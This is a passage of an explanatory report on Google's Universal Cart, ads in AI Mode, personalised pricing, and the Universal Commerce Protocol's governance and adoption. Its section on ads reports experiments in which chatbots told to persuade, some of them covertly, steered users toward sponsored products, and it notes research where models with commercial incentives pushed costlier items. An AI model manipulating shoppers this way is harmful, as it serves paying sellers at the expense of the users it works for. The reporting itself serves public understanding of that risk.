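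In December, California began examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The state could challenge the new terms without deciding who should pay when an agent buys the wrong item.

Federal banking agencies have moved more slowly. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* in September that the agencies had spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. On the same day, Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks had warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections. According to Chargeflow, the CFPB, which oversees Regulations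 E and Z, had not applied the regulations' tests of authority to AI agents by November.

Chargeflow also found no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK that was written for purchases by agents. It expects the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act to be the first. Until lawmakers or courts act, a US shopper's best protection against an agent's mistake is a credit card and a shop that accepts returns.

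## Advertising and whose interests the agent serves

Google advises shoppers and sells advertising to shops. On 20 May 2026, the day after it announced Universal Cart, it showed advertisers how they could appear in AI answers at Google Marketing Live, its annual advertising event. Returning a product only helps shoppers who know that something went wrong. Someone who pays $50 too much for an espresso machine because its maker bought a prominent place in an AI answer may never find out, since the machine arrives on time and works.

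### Recommendations, adverts, discounts and rankings

A product can appear in front of a shopper for different commercial reasons:

| | Why the product appears | In an AI answer | In a cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The software judges that it suits the request | An espresso machine on a list of easy-to-clean models | A part that fits the saved motherboard |
| Labelled advertisement | The seller paid, and the shopper can see this | A machine marked "Sponsored" | A sponsored alternative beside a saved machine |
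| Sponsored discount | The seller offers a lower price through an advertising campaign | 20 per cent off, marked "Sponsored deal" | The same deal on a saved item |
| Ranking shaped by commercial terms | The seller pays a fee or has a contract that improves its position | A machine listed first because its shop pays a higher commission | Shops that pay more listed first |

The cart examples are hypothetical. Google said at launch that the cart would show promo codes, but none of the four functions it listed was advertising. A code that anyone can use differs from a sponsored discount because the shop may not have paid Google to display it.

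A commercial ranking would be the hardest for shoppers to recognise, because it can look exactly like a recommendation. Google tells merchants that adopting native checkout does not affect how it ranks their offers. That rules out one possible commercial influence, but Rijo noted in October that Google had not disclosed how the cart ranks products.

### What Google showed advertisers

Two of the four new ad formats were for AI Mode, which has carried ads since May 2025, and the other two were for Search more widely. The table lists the formats in Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) and the two January products they build on.

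| Format | What triggers it | What the advertiser controls | Label | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Discovery ads | A specific question in AI Mode | Its own ad material, to which Gemini adds tailored text | "Sponsored" | In testing since May, no wider launch known |
| Highlighted Answers | A list of recommendations in AI Mode | Its own ad material, while Google decides whether the ad is eligible | "Sponsored" | In testing since May, no wider launch known |
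| AI-powered Shopping ads | A product search, such as for an espresso machine | Its product data, while Gemini picks the products and writes about them | Not specified in May | Promised for "the coming months", launch unconfirmed |
| Direct Offers | Google's AI judges that a deal is relevant | The deals, the eligible products and the limits | "Sponsored deal" | In a pilot since January |
| Business Agent for Leads | Someone clicks "Chat" in an ad | The website from which the agent answers | Part of an ad | Open beta in the US |
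| Business Agent | A shopper starts a chat with a brand in Search | Whether to switch it on, and how it presents the brand | Carries the brand's name | Live since 12 January |

Highlighted Answers come closest to mixing advertising with advice. If someone asks for the best language apps for a trip, an advertiser's app can appear in the list of recommendations itself. Google says it will label these ads and that only "highly relevant, high-quality ads" qualify.

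Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads also include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", which is Gemini's evaluation of the product, shown next to the advertiser's own material. The text may well be independent of the advertiser, but Google both writes it and earns money from the ad. For AI-powered Shopping ads, Google told advertisers that Gemini would write an explainer "highlighting why your product may be the right choice". That sounds more like a sales pitch than an evaluation, and Google did not say whether an explainer could mention a product's drawbacks.

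Direct Offers began as a way to show discounts to people who seem ready to buy. Srinivasan's *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a stylish rug that can survive dinner parties and sees a rug shop's discount with the results. The shop enters the discount in its campaign settings, and Google decides when to show it. According to Accelerated Digital Media's *Google's “Direct Offers” Pilot is Bringing Paid Ads to AI Mode*, advertisers do not choose keywords or bid in a conventional auction, and cannot pay to make the AI recommend their products.

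In May, Google said Gemini would soon put together deals itself, such as product bundles, within limits the retailer sets. It also announced native checkout for Direct Offers and planned to include travel companies such as Booking and Expedia. Since Google chooses who sees an offer, two shoppers may see different prices for the same product.

Both versions of Business Agent represent the seller. The first answers product questions "in a brand's voice", and its first users included Lowe's and Reebok. A shopper who asks Reebok's agent for the best running shoe should not expect it to suggest Nike. This is no worse than asking an assistant in a Reebok shop, as long as the shopper knows whose agent it is. The second version, for leads (potential customers who leave their details), answers questions inside an ad. PPC Land's *Google's new AI Search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers* reported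 that the beta of this second version was open to English-language accounts.

Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) described tools for merchants. One shows how often a brand appears in Google's AI answers compared with similar brands. Ask Advisor, an assistant that can manage a merchant's listings and campaigns, was "coming soon". Merchants can also add "conversational attributes" to their product data, including answers to common questions, which could help an unadvertised product appear in more answers. Google also promised UCP checkout in YouTube Shopping ads. Southern reported in September that a YouTube ads beta and wider AI insights had begun to roll out, which suggests at least some of these tools have reached merchants.

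Google built these formats with its Gemini models, but none of them was for the Gemini app. PPC Land's *Why Google won't put ads in Gemini* quoted a Google vice president in December 2025 as saying there were "no current plans" for ads in the app. By April, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to the idea and said a format that worked in AI Mode "would transfer successfully" to the app, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is open to putting ads in standalone Gemini app* (2026).

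Google has put more ads in AI Mode. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 28 October that Google was extending them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to answers to follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) described a conversation on 6 November in which rows of sponsored phones and cases followed two of the answers. US advertisers cannot opt out of these placements, and Google does not tell them where in a conversation their ads appeared.

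### How Google earns from a purchase

Google appears to charge no commission on purchases in Universal Cart. Its guidance for merchants mentions none. In January, nine months before the cart launched, a Shopify spokesperson said that sales through AI Mode and Gemini would carry no additional fees "for now", according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. Google's launch post did not mention what merchants pay, and large retailers could have private terms. Free checkout would continue the policy that Ready (2020) announced for Google's previous checkout service in *Buy on Google is now open and commission-free*.

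OpenAI tried charging Shopify merchants 4 per cent of purchases made through ChatGPT's checkout, on top of Shopify's usual fees, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026). The fee ended when OpenAI removed the checkout on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Amazon charges independent sellers on its marketplace more, usually between 8 and 15 per cent of the price.

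Advertising can earn Google more than any of these commissions. Suppose a shop pays Google 60 cents each time someone clicks an ad for $100 running shoes, and 4 in every 100 clicks lead to a sale. The shop pays $60 for four sales, or $15 a pair, while a 4 per cent commission would be $4 a pair. If the shopper finds the same shoes in a free listing and pays through native checkout, Google apparently earns nothing directly from the sale.

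Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) says that Google's parent company took in $63.35 billion from "Google Search and other" in the third quarter, about half of its total revenue. To earn as much from a 4 per cent commission, Google would need almost $1.6 trillion of sales in three months, several times what Americans spend online. Google can therefore afford to offer free checkout if it keeps shoppers and advertisers on its services.

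Google also has a reason to put more ads in AI answers. Search revenue grew by 12 per cent in that quarter, but Southern (2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*) reported that growth had slowed for a second quarter in a row, partly because AI Mode earns less. Two weeks later, Rijo (2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*) described one AI Mode answer with four sponsored placements.

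AI Mode may eventually be worth more to advertisers than ordinary search because people reveal more about what they want. Srinivasan said in PPC Land's *Google unveils shopping ads in AI Mode* that conversations give "a lot more context into the user journey", including whether someone is looking for inspiration or is ready to buy. Queries in AI Mode are two to three times as long as those in ordinary search.

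### Can an agent funded by sellers serve the buyer?

The argument that it cannot has four premises:

1. Sellers provide most of the money, while buyers use the agent free.
2. A company tends to design its product to suit the people who pay for it.
3. Sellers pay to have their products chosen, whether or not those products are best for the buyer.
4. Buyers usually cannot tell when the agent has put a seller's interest ahead of theirs.

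The first premise is broadly true of Google Search and increasingly true of Google's agent, now that Tasks is free in some countries. But Google could pay for Tasks with revenue from subscriptions to its other services, and there is no evidence so far that advertising funds it.

The second premise leaves out that advertisers pay for access to shoppers. If Gemini often recommended bad espresso machines, people would use something else and the advertisers would follow them. But the risk of losing shoppers only discourages recommendations they recognise as bad, and does little to prevent ones that are slightly worse or $20 too expensive.

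The third premise is often true even when sellers are honest. A maker that earns $90 on each machine can pay more for clicks than one that earns $30, and the extra profit may come from a higher price. But a seller wastes money on clicks from people who don't want its product, so it has some reason to aim for a good match.

If all four premises hold, the agent will sometimes favour sellers at the buyer's expense, but it may still serve the buyer well in other cases. For example, someone who asks an ad-funded agent for a common phone charger may get good advice, because many chargers are equally suitable and the advertised one may be among them.

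Google responds that ads in AI Mode appear only when a conversation has commercial relevance, and in sections "clearly labeled" as sponsored. It also says its role has "always" been to connect shoppers with businesses. Google has sold ads alongside search results since 2000, and people have continued to find the unpaid results useful.

This answer is harder to defend when the best product does not advertise. Suppose a shopper wants an easy-to-clean espresso machine for less than $350. A small maker sells the most suitable one for $280 and buys no ads. A bigger brand advertises a slightly worse machine for $330.

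The bigger brand's machine meets both requirements, so it passes any reasonable test of relevance. The shopper can learn from the label that the brand paid, but not that a better and cheaper machine exists. To discover that, the shopper has to see the small maker's machine in the unpaid part of the answer. It could well appear there, since shops can list products on Google for free, and the shopper could then compare the two much as on an ordinary results page.

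The comparison becomes less fair if Gemini writes a tailored explanation of the advertised machine and only a single line about the other one. If several ads come first on a phone screen, the shopper may not scroll far enough to see the small maker's machine.

Ad labels may not help if an agent chooses a product and presents only that one for approval. It is unclear whether paid placement can affect what Tasks selects. Agents do not have to favour ads, and in Allouah and colleagues' experiment they were slightly less likely to choose products marked "Sponsored". An agent that ignored ads could protect shoppers better than they protect themselves, but it would be of little use to the advertisers who pay Google.

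### Whether people notice and trust ads in AI answers

The fourth premise is the easiest to test. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

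| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

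The accuracy figure is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that the chatbot had actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and most participants did not notice any. In the basic persuasion group only 22.3 per cent did, but they were usually right about which books were promoted.

Telling the model to persuade had a large effect, but moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The chatbots praised sponsored books at length, but praise was not the best predictor of a sponsored choice. Participants chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot added caveats to the others or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics the models used.

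This suggests that Google's labelled rows of products are a smaller concern than text Gemini writes to promote one of them. A tailored explainer is closer to the persuading chatbot, although there is no evidence that Google instructs Gemini to play down products that aren't sponsored.

The experiment shows that chatbots can steer people's choices, but it is weaker evidence that this steering harms people. A sponsored novel is not necessarily worse than an unsponsored one. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of their book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after participants learned which books the researchers had sponsored. People might also take more care over a $330 espresso machine than over an e-book that costs less than $10. But real advertisers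 can match products to people, which could make persuasion more effective than it was with books sponsored at random.

Labels reduced the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but even after a 12-point fall, people using the persuading chatbot would still make far more sponsored choices than people using the neutral one.

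A warning that the agent is trying to persuade the user might be more effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people who discussed public policy with a chatbot. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence, and 79.1 per cent of those who saw the disclosure correctly remembered it. The result may not carry over to shopping, because policy opinions are different from purchases. The study also gives a reason to distrust surveys about labels, since 29.5 per cent of the group that saw no label said they had seen one telling them they were talking to an AI.

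In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot often worried that companies had paid for their websites to appear among its sources, but could not tell whether this happened. They were less troubled by the idea that Copilot favoured Microsoft's own links. In a survey reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6 per cent of participants called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2 per cent called them acceptable. The survey had only 48 participants and dates from April 2025, before Google put ads in AI Mode.

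Google points instead to people's behavior, saying they click on sponsored and unpaid products in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. Schwartz was unsure what to make of this, since product lists are highly visual, and asked how ads with text links compare. Similar rates could mean that shoppers find the ads just as useful, or that they don't notice which products are ads. Google could test this by briefly hiding the labels from a small group of users. If that group clicked on the ads no more often than everyone else, the labels would be making little difference to what people choose.

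## Personal data and personalised prices

Shops could use personal data to change the price of a product a shopper has already chosen. Critics raised this possibility as soon as Google launched UCP in January 2026. Whether it can happen in Universal Cart depends mainly on what a shop knows about the shopper when it sets the price.

### What Google holds and what it passes on

Google's general privacy policy lets the company combine data from its different services. Its public descriptions of the cart are narrower:

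| Data | What Google has described | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Saved items | The cart keeps them and watches their price and stock | Google could use them to target adverts |
| Cards and loyalty schemes in Google Wallet | The cart suggests which card to use | They could indicate how much someone can afford |
| Searches and Gemini chats | Shoppers can save products while using either | Google could combine them with shops' records to influence what people buy and pay |
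| Gmail and YouTube | Google said in May that people would be able to add products there | Emails and viewing history could shape recommendations |

The May announcement is weak evidence that the cart uses email, because an "Add to cart" button in Gmail would not require access to anyone's messages. The announcement does not rule out that the cart uses email.

The data a shop receives is better documented. Google's *Risk signals*, a page for developers, lists what Google sends during native checkout. The list includes the buyer's name, Google email address, phone number and addresses, as well as the IP address, device type, time zone, browser, language and browser window size. It also includes the results of card checks, such as whether the security code matched. It does not include searches, chats, emails or YouTube history.

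The order in which a shop receives data affects how it can personalise prices. The shop sets its first total without knowing who the buyer is, then gets their name and can update the total once. Most of the device data come later, with the payment. A shop could therefore recognise a regular customer before it settles the total, but it would usually get the device data too late to charge someone more for having an expensive computer.

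The shop also has the buyer's details after the sale. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Buyer Consent* (2026) describes an optional extension for telling the shop whether the buyer agrees to analytics, stored preferences, marketing and the sale of their data. Each field is also optional, so a shop can receive an order without knowing the buyer's wishes on any of these.

### Four practices and one pair of shoes

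People use "personalised pricing" for several different things. Suppose a pair of running shoes normally costs $120.

| Practice | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal discount | One person's price goes down | A customer who has not ordered for a year gets 15 per cent off and pays $102 |
| Upselling | The product | Someone looking at the $120 pair sees a better-cushioned pair that costs everyone $160 |
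| Dynamic pricing | Everyone's price, over time | The shoes cost $120 on Monday and $135 on Saturday, when more people want them |
| Surveillance pricing | Each person's price, based on data about them | At the same moment, someone whose searches suggest a race on Sunday sees $138 and someone else sees $114 |

Lindsay Owens, head of the Groundwork Collaborative, a US economic policy think tank, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 4 August. Her testimony, *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026), defined surveillance pricing broadly as "charging different people different prices for the same item based on personal data". That would include the $102 offer, since the shop chose the customer based on her purchase history.

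The broad definition makes sense because personal discounts can have the same effect as a surcharge. The shop could raise its list price to $138 and send most people a personal code for $18 off. They would still pay $120, while the runner with a race on Sunday would get no code and pay $138. Whether a personal discount is harmless therefore depends on what the list price would have been without it, which shoppers can't see.

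Individual prices can also help people. Someone who can afford only $100 for shoes can't buy a pair priced at $120 for everyone, but can buy it at a personal price of $95. But many Americans seem unwilling to trade data for such offers. Owens cites a poll that her own organisation ran with Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. In it, 72 per cent preferred smaller average discounts to giving up personal data for pricing.

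A shop needs very little data to set different prices. In one of Owens's examples, The Princeton Review charged more for test preparation in ZIP codes with large Asian populations, and a ZIP code is the first thing a shop learns in native checkout. She also cites the travel site Orbitz, which showed Mac users different and often more expensive options. This is closer to upselling than to charging them more for the same room.

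### The dispute over UCP

Owens made her first criticisms on X on 11 and 12 January. She warned that combining search history, AI conversations and retailers' data could create "the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze", according to PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate*. Google replied within two days that her claims about pricing were "inaccurate". It said it strictly prohibited retailers from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites. It added that upselling only meant showing people premium options, and that retailers could not use Direct Offers, its pilot for targeted discounts, to raise prices. A spokesperson also said that Google's Business Agent could not use an individual's data to change a retailer's prices, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of ‘surveillance pricing’* (2026).

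Google's rule would stop a shop from charging $138 in the cart for shoes that cost $120 on its website, but not from listing them at $138 in both places and sending most people a discount code. It is also unclear how the rule works if the website shows different prices to different visitors. In August, Owens argued that consumers cannot rely on a rule set by a platform whose paying customers are retailers. Because the rule is Google's own and not part of UCP, it doesn't cover other companies' agents.

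Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter with twelve questions on 3 February. She asked, among other things, what user data Google would give retailers, whether it would merge Gemini chats with data from Search, Gmail and Maps, and whether shoppers would see personalised prices. She requested answers by 17 February, but Google does not appear to have published any. Its developer pages partly answer the question about what data retailers would receive, but not the one about merging data.

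Warren's letter overstates one of Google's statements. She wrote that Google had "admitted" it would use sensitive data to help retailers sell people more expensive products, and cited Google's reply on X. In that reply, as PPC Land quotes it, Google defends upselling but does not mention sensitive data.

Warren also feared that shops' AI agents could learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement, because each would try to maximise profit. UCP's checkout passes messages between a shopper's agent and a shop, and does not require shops to communicate with each other. Prices that are easy for software to read might still help shops follow their rivals' increases, but they would equally help a shopper's agent find the cheapest offer.

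After Google announced the cart in May, Owens extended her criticism to it. In her August testimony, she imagined a parent who asks Gemini about a child's fever and then tells it to order a thermometer and medicine. She argued that the assistant could detect the urgency and charge this parent more than other customers. In Google's checkout, however, the shop sets the price, so Google would first have to give the shop some information about the fever.

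Gemini could more easily increase the parent's bill by recommending a $45 thermometer when a $15 one would do. Owens cites research in which language models with commercial incentives steered users to more expensive products. She also reports that Walmart app users who use its assistant, Sparky, spend roughly 35 per cent more than those who don't. Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, since people with more to buy may be more likely to use it.

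### What the specification allows

Both critics relied on published plans for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Its *Roadmap* includes tools for businesses to offer "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". The roadmap is explicitly not a commitment, and this line concerns which products people see, not what they pay. According to PPC Land, Owens described her concern as being about "proposed eventual capabilities".

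The specification already lets an agent send some of that context, through an optional field that briefly describes what the buyer wants. One example in the Universal Commerce Protocol's checkout rules is "looking for a gift under $50". A shop that knows someone's budget could show them a $49 gift instead of a $30 one. An agent could in principle also mention an urgent need for a thermometer. The rules advise against including context that identifies the buyer and list its purposes as relevance, recommendations and personalisation, but they do not forbid a shop from using it to set a price. Google's list of checkout data does not indicate that Google fills in this field.

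Quoting the rules for linking a shopper's Google and store accounts, Warren wrote that the ability to choose which retailer data to share "should be hidden in the consent screen shown to the user". The January version of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability* (2026) states that shops should hide the "scope complexity". A scope is a permission, and the passage advises shops to show one general line, such as permission to manage checkout sessions, instead of separate lines for creating, updating and cancelling them. It does not tell shops to hide the sharing of data.

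Still, the January text supported her broader concern about consent. It proposed asking shoppers for every permission UCP might need, even ones the shop did not support. The August version of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability* instead requires agents to request only the permissions they intend to use. Google's *Identity linking* still recommends a single consent screen for two different permissions, to manage checkouts and to read orders. A shopper who wants member prices but would rather keep past orders private may therefore have to accept both or neither.

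The August text also contains the best evidence for the critics' view, because it lists "personalized pricing" as an example of what a shop can provide once a shopper has linked their account. This probably refers to member discounts, which the document mentions elsewhere, but the wording does not rule out higher prices. The shop can use what it knows about a signed-in shopper regardless of which permissions they have given the agent.

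UCP therefore makes individual prices technically possible, as an ordinary shop website does when a customer signs in. The critics have not shown that Google sends people's search or chat histories to shops, or that anyone has paid a personal surcharge in Universal Cart. Such a surcharge would be hard to detect because, as Owens points out, a shopper would have to compare prices across different people, devices and places at the same time.

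### Who can follow up an abandoned cart

Retargeting means showing people adverts for products they have already looked at. A shop can retarget someone who leaves the $120 shoes in a basket on its own website.

When the same person saves the shoes in Universal Cart, Google has the record, and the shop should learn nothing before a transfer. However, according to the Traditional Chinese version of Google's guide, the first click on "Add to cart" triggers a request to the shop, although the same passage also describes that request as part of a transfer. The sample request contains only a product code and a quantity, so even if the shop received it at the first click, it would know that someone had saved the shoes but not whom to remind.

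Google can contact that person through the cart's alerts, which it sends when the price drops or the item is back in stock. This makes the alerts an awkward way for the shop to reach them. Suppose 1,000 people save the shoes. On its own site, the shop could send a reminder, and if 2 per cent of them bought a pair, it would sell 20 pairs at $120. To trigger a price alert in Google's cart, it would have to cut the price, perhaps to $110, and would earn $10 less on every pair it would have sold anyway.

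The shop could also buy adverts from Google, but it is unclear whether Google lets advertisers target people by the items they have saved. If it did, a rival could also pay to reach them. Cart transfer gives the shop back some of its usual options, because it can treat a shopper who reaches its website and then leaves like any other visitor.

### Which laws cover an agent's offer

The laws that apply most clearly to personalised prices require sellers to disclose them, while newer laws and bills would ban some of them.

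| Law | What it does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Online sellers must tell consumers if automated decision-making personalised the price | In force since May 2022 |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm set a price using the consumer's personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| New Jersey's Fair Pricing Protection Act | Bans retailers from using personal data to set individual prices for groceries and other household essentials | Signed in July 2026, start date unclear |
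| New York's One Fair Price Act | Would ban surveillance pricing more broadly | Passed by the legislature by August 2026, final outcome unclear |
| Federal One Fair Price Act | Would ban the use of personal data to set individual prices | Before Congress in August 2026 |

Owens counted more than 40 bills on the subject in 24 states and cities in 2026. In January, New York's attorney general began an investigation, based on Groundwork's research, into pricing experiments at the grocery delivery company Instacart.

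New York's disclosure law covers sellers that advertise a personalised price directly or indirectly, so it should apply to an offer in Google's cart. If the shop used the runner's data to set the $138 price, it would have to say so in a notice on Google's screen. UCP's "disclosure" warnings would suit this purpose, because an agent must show them next to the product. But a notice helps little when an agent buys while the shopper is away, because nobody reads it before the purchase. A ban would still protect the shopper.

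New Jersey's law also applies to the retailer, which still sets the price when an agent places the order. The law might cover the thermometer, depending on what counts as a household essential, but probably not the running shoes. Direct Offers are harder to classify because the retailer chooses the size of the discount and Google chooses who sees it. A law aimed at whoever sets the price may not cover Google's choice.

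Pricing laws also do little about upselling, since everyone pays the same $160 for the better shoes. Owens wants AI agents that spend a consumer's money to have the same duties as a human broker, who must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts. She says the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner published as a discussion draft in June, would impose these duties. Under such a rule, Gemini could still suggest the $160 pair, but only if it suited the runner better, and Google would have to disclose any payment it received for the suggestion.

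## Whether an open protocol makes an open market

A shopper who distrusts Google's agent can use another only if that agent can buy from the same shops. Google argues that UCP keeps this choice available because it is an open standard, but UCP meets some definitions of "open" better than others.

| Sense of "open" | Whether UCP qualifies |
|---|---|
| Anyone can read and reuse the specification | Yes |
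| Several companies govern it | Partly, since Google and Shopify hold half the votes on technical matters |
| Any shop can connect | Any shop can publish a profile, but Google selects the shops that can sell through its own checkout |
| Any agent can buy | At Shopify stores, any agent can fill a cart, but only trusted agents can complete the purchase |

### The licence

Google published the specification on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Rijo. Anyone may copy it, change it and sell software based on it without paying Google or asking permission. Contributors also license any patents their contributions rely on. A two-person start-up can therefore build a UCP agent on the same legal terms as Microsoft.

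A company that disliked UCP's direction could publish its own version, but it would need new names for its functions. Under the namespace check, agents accept official functions such as dev.ucp.shopping.checkout only from the ucp.dev domain, which Google holds on behalf of the project. Existing agents would ignore the renamed functions until their developers added support. The right to copy UCP therefore gives a company little leverage unless many shops and agents switch together.

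### Who controls the standard

UCP has two councils. The Tech Council reviews and votes on changes to the specification. The Governing Council owns UCP's assets, can add or remove Tech Council members, and can veto the Tech Council's decisions.

On 24 April 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair on the UCP Tech Council, according to PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026). Walmart helped develop UCP but is not on this list. According to *UCP Tech Council Expands*, Google and Shopify have four seats each and the other eight companies have one each.

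The expansion reduced the founders' power. UCP's *Governance* describes an earlier council of 12 seats, where Google and Shopify's eight votes were enough to pass anything. They now have eight votes out of 16, so they need support from at least one other company. The other companies hold the other eight votes, so they can block the founders if they all agree, but cannot overrule them. Outside members serve six-month terms, so the membership may have changed since October.

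Google has more power on the Governing Council. Google and Shopify have one seat each, and the council fills a third seat every year. For the first year, the rules left that seat open and gave Google its vote, so Google could outvote Shopify two to one. Disputes about UCP's scope or business strategy go to this council. A major new version can be approved only if every member attends or sends a representative, so Shopify might be able to delay one by staying away.

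These rules date from April. The number of Tech Council seats has changed since then, so other provisions may have too. If the first year began with UCP's launch, Google's extra vote should expire in January 2027. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance but does not appear to have announced a similar transfer for UCP.

A seat on the Tech Council lets a company debate and vote on changes, and ask the Governing Council to review a decision. The published rules do not require members to use UCP in their own shops, admit other companies' agents or drop rival standards. Stripe joined although it had developed ACP with OpenAI, and Amazon joined after blocking several companies' AI bots. None of the five newcomers had brought a large group of stores to UCP by mid-May, according to UCP Checker's *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026). A company can also join defensively, because members learn of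 changes early and can oppose those that would hurt their business.

The announcement of the new members claimed that the industry was "converging on UCP as the single open standard for agentic commerce", but membership alone is poor evidence for that. German trade publications pointed out that no European or Asian company had a seat.

On 5 May the council added an "attribution" field to carts, checkouts and orders. The field can carry the codes that Google, Facebook and TikTok attach to ad clicks, so a shop could use it to learn that an agent's $60 lamp order began with an ad. Any advertising company can use the field, but Google and Meta, which both sell ads, have an obvious interest in it and vote on the council.

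### How many shops have adopted UCP

In September 2026, Rijo's guide to UCP still put the number of adopting sites at 26. That figure comes from a 21 May count by Originality.ai, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text. PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* (2026) explains that Originality.ai used the search service PublicWWW to look for UCP's standard file path across more than 3 million websites. The company found no public profile on the main domains of the companies Google had named in January.

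Nine days before that report, UCP Checker had counted 5,294 stores with valid profiles. The difference probably comes from the method. PublicWWW searches the source code of web pages, but a shop's home page doesn't have to include the address of its UCP profile, so a search for that address would miss most shops that have one. UCP Checker looks for each shop's profile and tests whether it is valid. It sells UCP tools, so it benefits from signs of growth, but it openly reports how much that growth depends on Shopify.

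The UK marketing agency Varn (2026) tested large retailers with a tool from the internet company Cloudflare. LLMBase's *Agent standards* republishes Cloudflare's own data, and Lumar's *UCP profile* reports checks on well-known brands.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | UCP Checker | 5,294 stores, 99% of them on Shopify | Includes only stores its software has found |
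| 21 May | Originality.ai | 26 sites | Probably misses profiles that web pages don't mention |
| June | Varn | 12% of the large UK retailers tested were ready for UCP | Gemini drew up the initial list of 100, and Varn excluded sites that blocked the tool |
| Late August | LLMBase | 3,681 sites | Does not state how many sites Cloudflare checked |
| September | Lumar | Live profiles only at stores on Shopify | Missed the small number that UCP Checker had found elsewhere |

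The current total is probably far above every count in the table. Lumar reports that Shopify turned UCP on by default for every store in June, and Shopify, which says it has millions of merchants, also describes them as "UCP-enabled by default". But for most of these merchants, Shopify made the decision to adopt UCP.

Adoption was much slower where shops had to do the work themselves. By May, UCP Checker had found 642 custom-built sites that had attempted a profile, but only 45 had a valid one. Its count of stores grew 32 per cent in a month, mainly because software found existing stores faster. Only six stores supported identity linking, and only one supported AP2 mandates.

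The large retailers matter more for competition, and they can use an open standard without giving every agent access to their shops. Target, Walmart, Wayfair, Etsy and Nike published no UCP profile when Lumar checked, although several of them sell through Google. They may have given Google the details privately or put their profiles at addresses Lumar did not check. Either way, a new agent finds no profile at the standard address on Target's website, while Google's software can already sell Target's goods.

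### Publishing a profile and getting onto Google

Any compatible agent can try to open a checkout with a shop once the shop publishes a valid UCP profile, but the shop cannot sell through Google's native checkout until Google selects it. Rijo notes that Google has not revealed how many merchants it has admitted.

Google has reasons to be selective, since accepting every shop would let in fake ones. It also keeps its own services separate from the standard. In March, it announced new UCP functions and, "separately", a simpler way for shops to join those services. But a shop owner who hears that UCP is open to everyone could easily assume that a valid profile is enough to join Google's services.

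Shops on Shopify have an easier start but less control. In *Can a third-party app extend the UCP profile at /.well-known/ucp?*, a Shopify employee tells developers that they cannot add to or change a merchant's profile. The developer of a rewards app had wanted to use the profile to tell agents that shoppers earn rewards for buying. UCP lets any company create such an extension, but at most of the shops that support UCP, Shopify decides whether agents can discover it.

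### Which agents can buy

On 17 June, Shopify stopped requiring developers to get approval before building agents for its stores. Shopify's *Agentic commerce for every developer* (2026) promised access to "the full flow, from product search to checkout". Developers can now reach millions of merchants once they register their agent's profile.

According to Shopify's technical guide, *Build commerce agents with UCP*, an ordinary agent can find a product, add it to a cart and open a checkout, but must then send the shopper to the merchant's site to pay. Only agents with a higher level of trust can complete the order. Shopify has good reason to be careful with unknown software that spends other people's money, but the rule favours established companies, because a new agent has to earn that trust while its rivals already offer a simpler checkout.

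Outside Shopify, each shop decides for itself which agents to accept, though a rejected agent could still try its ordinary web pages.

### Google's case for a shared standard

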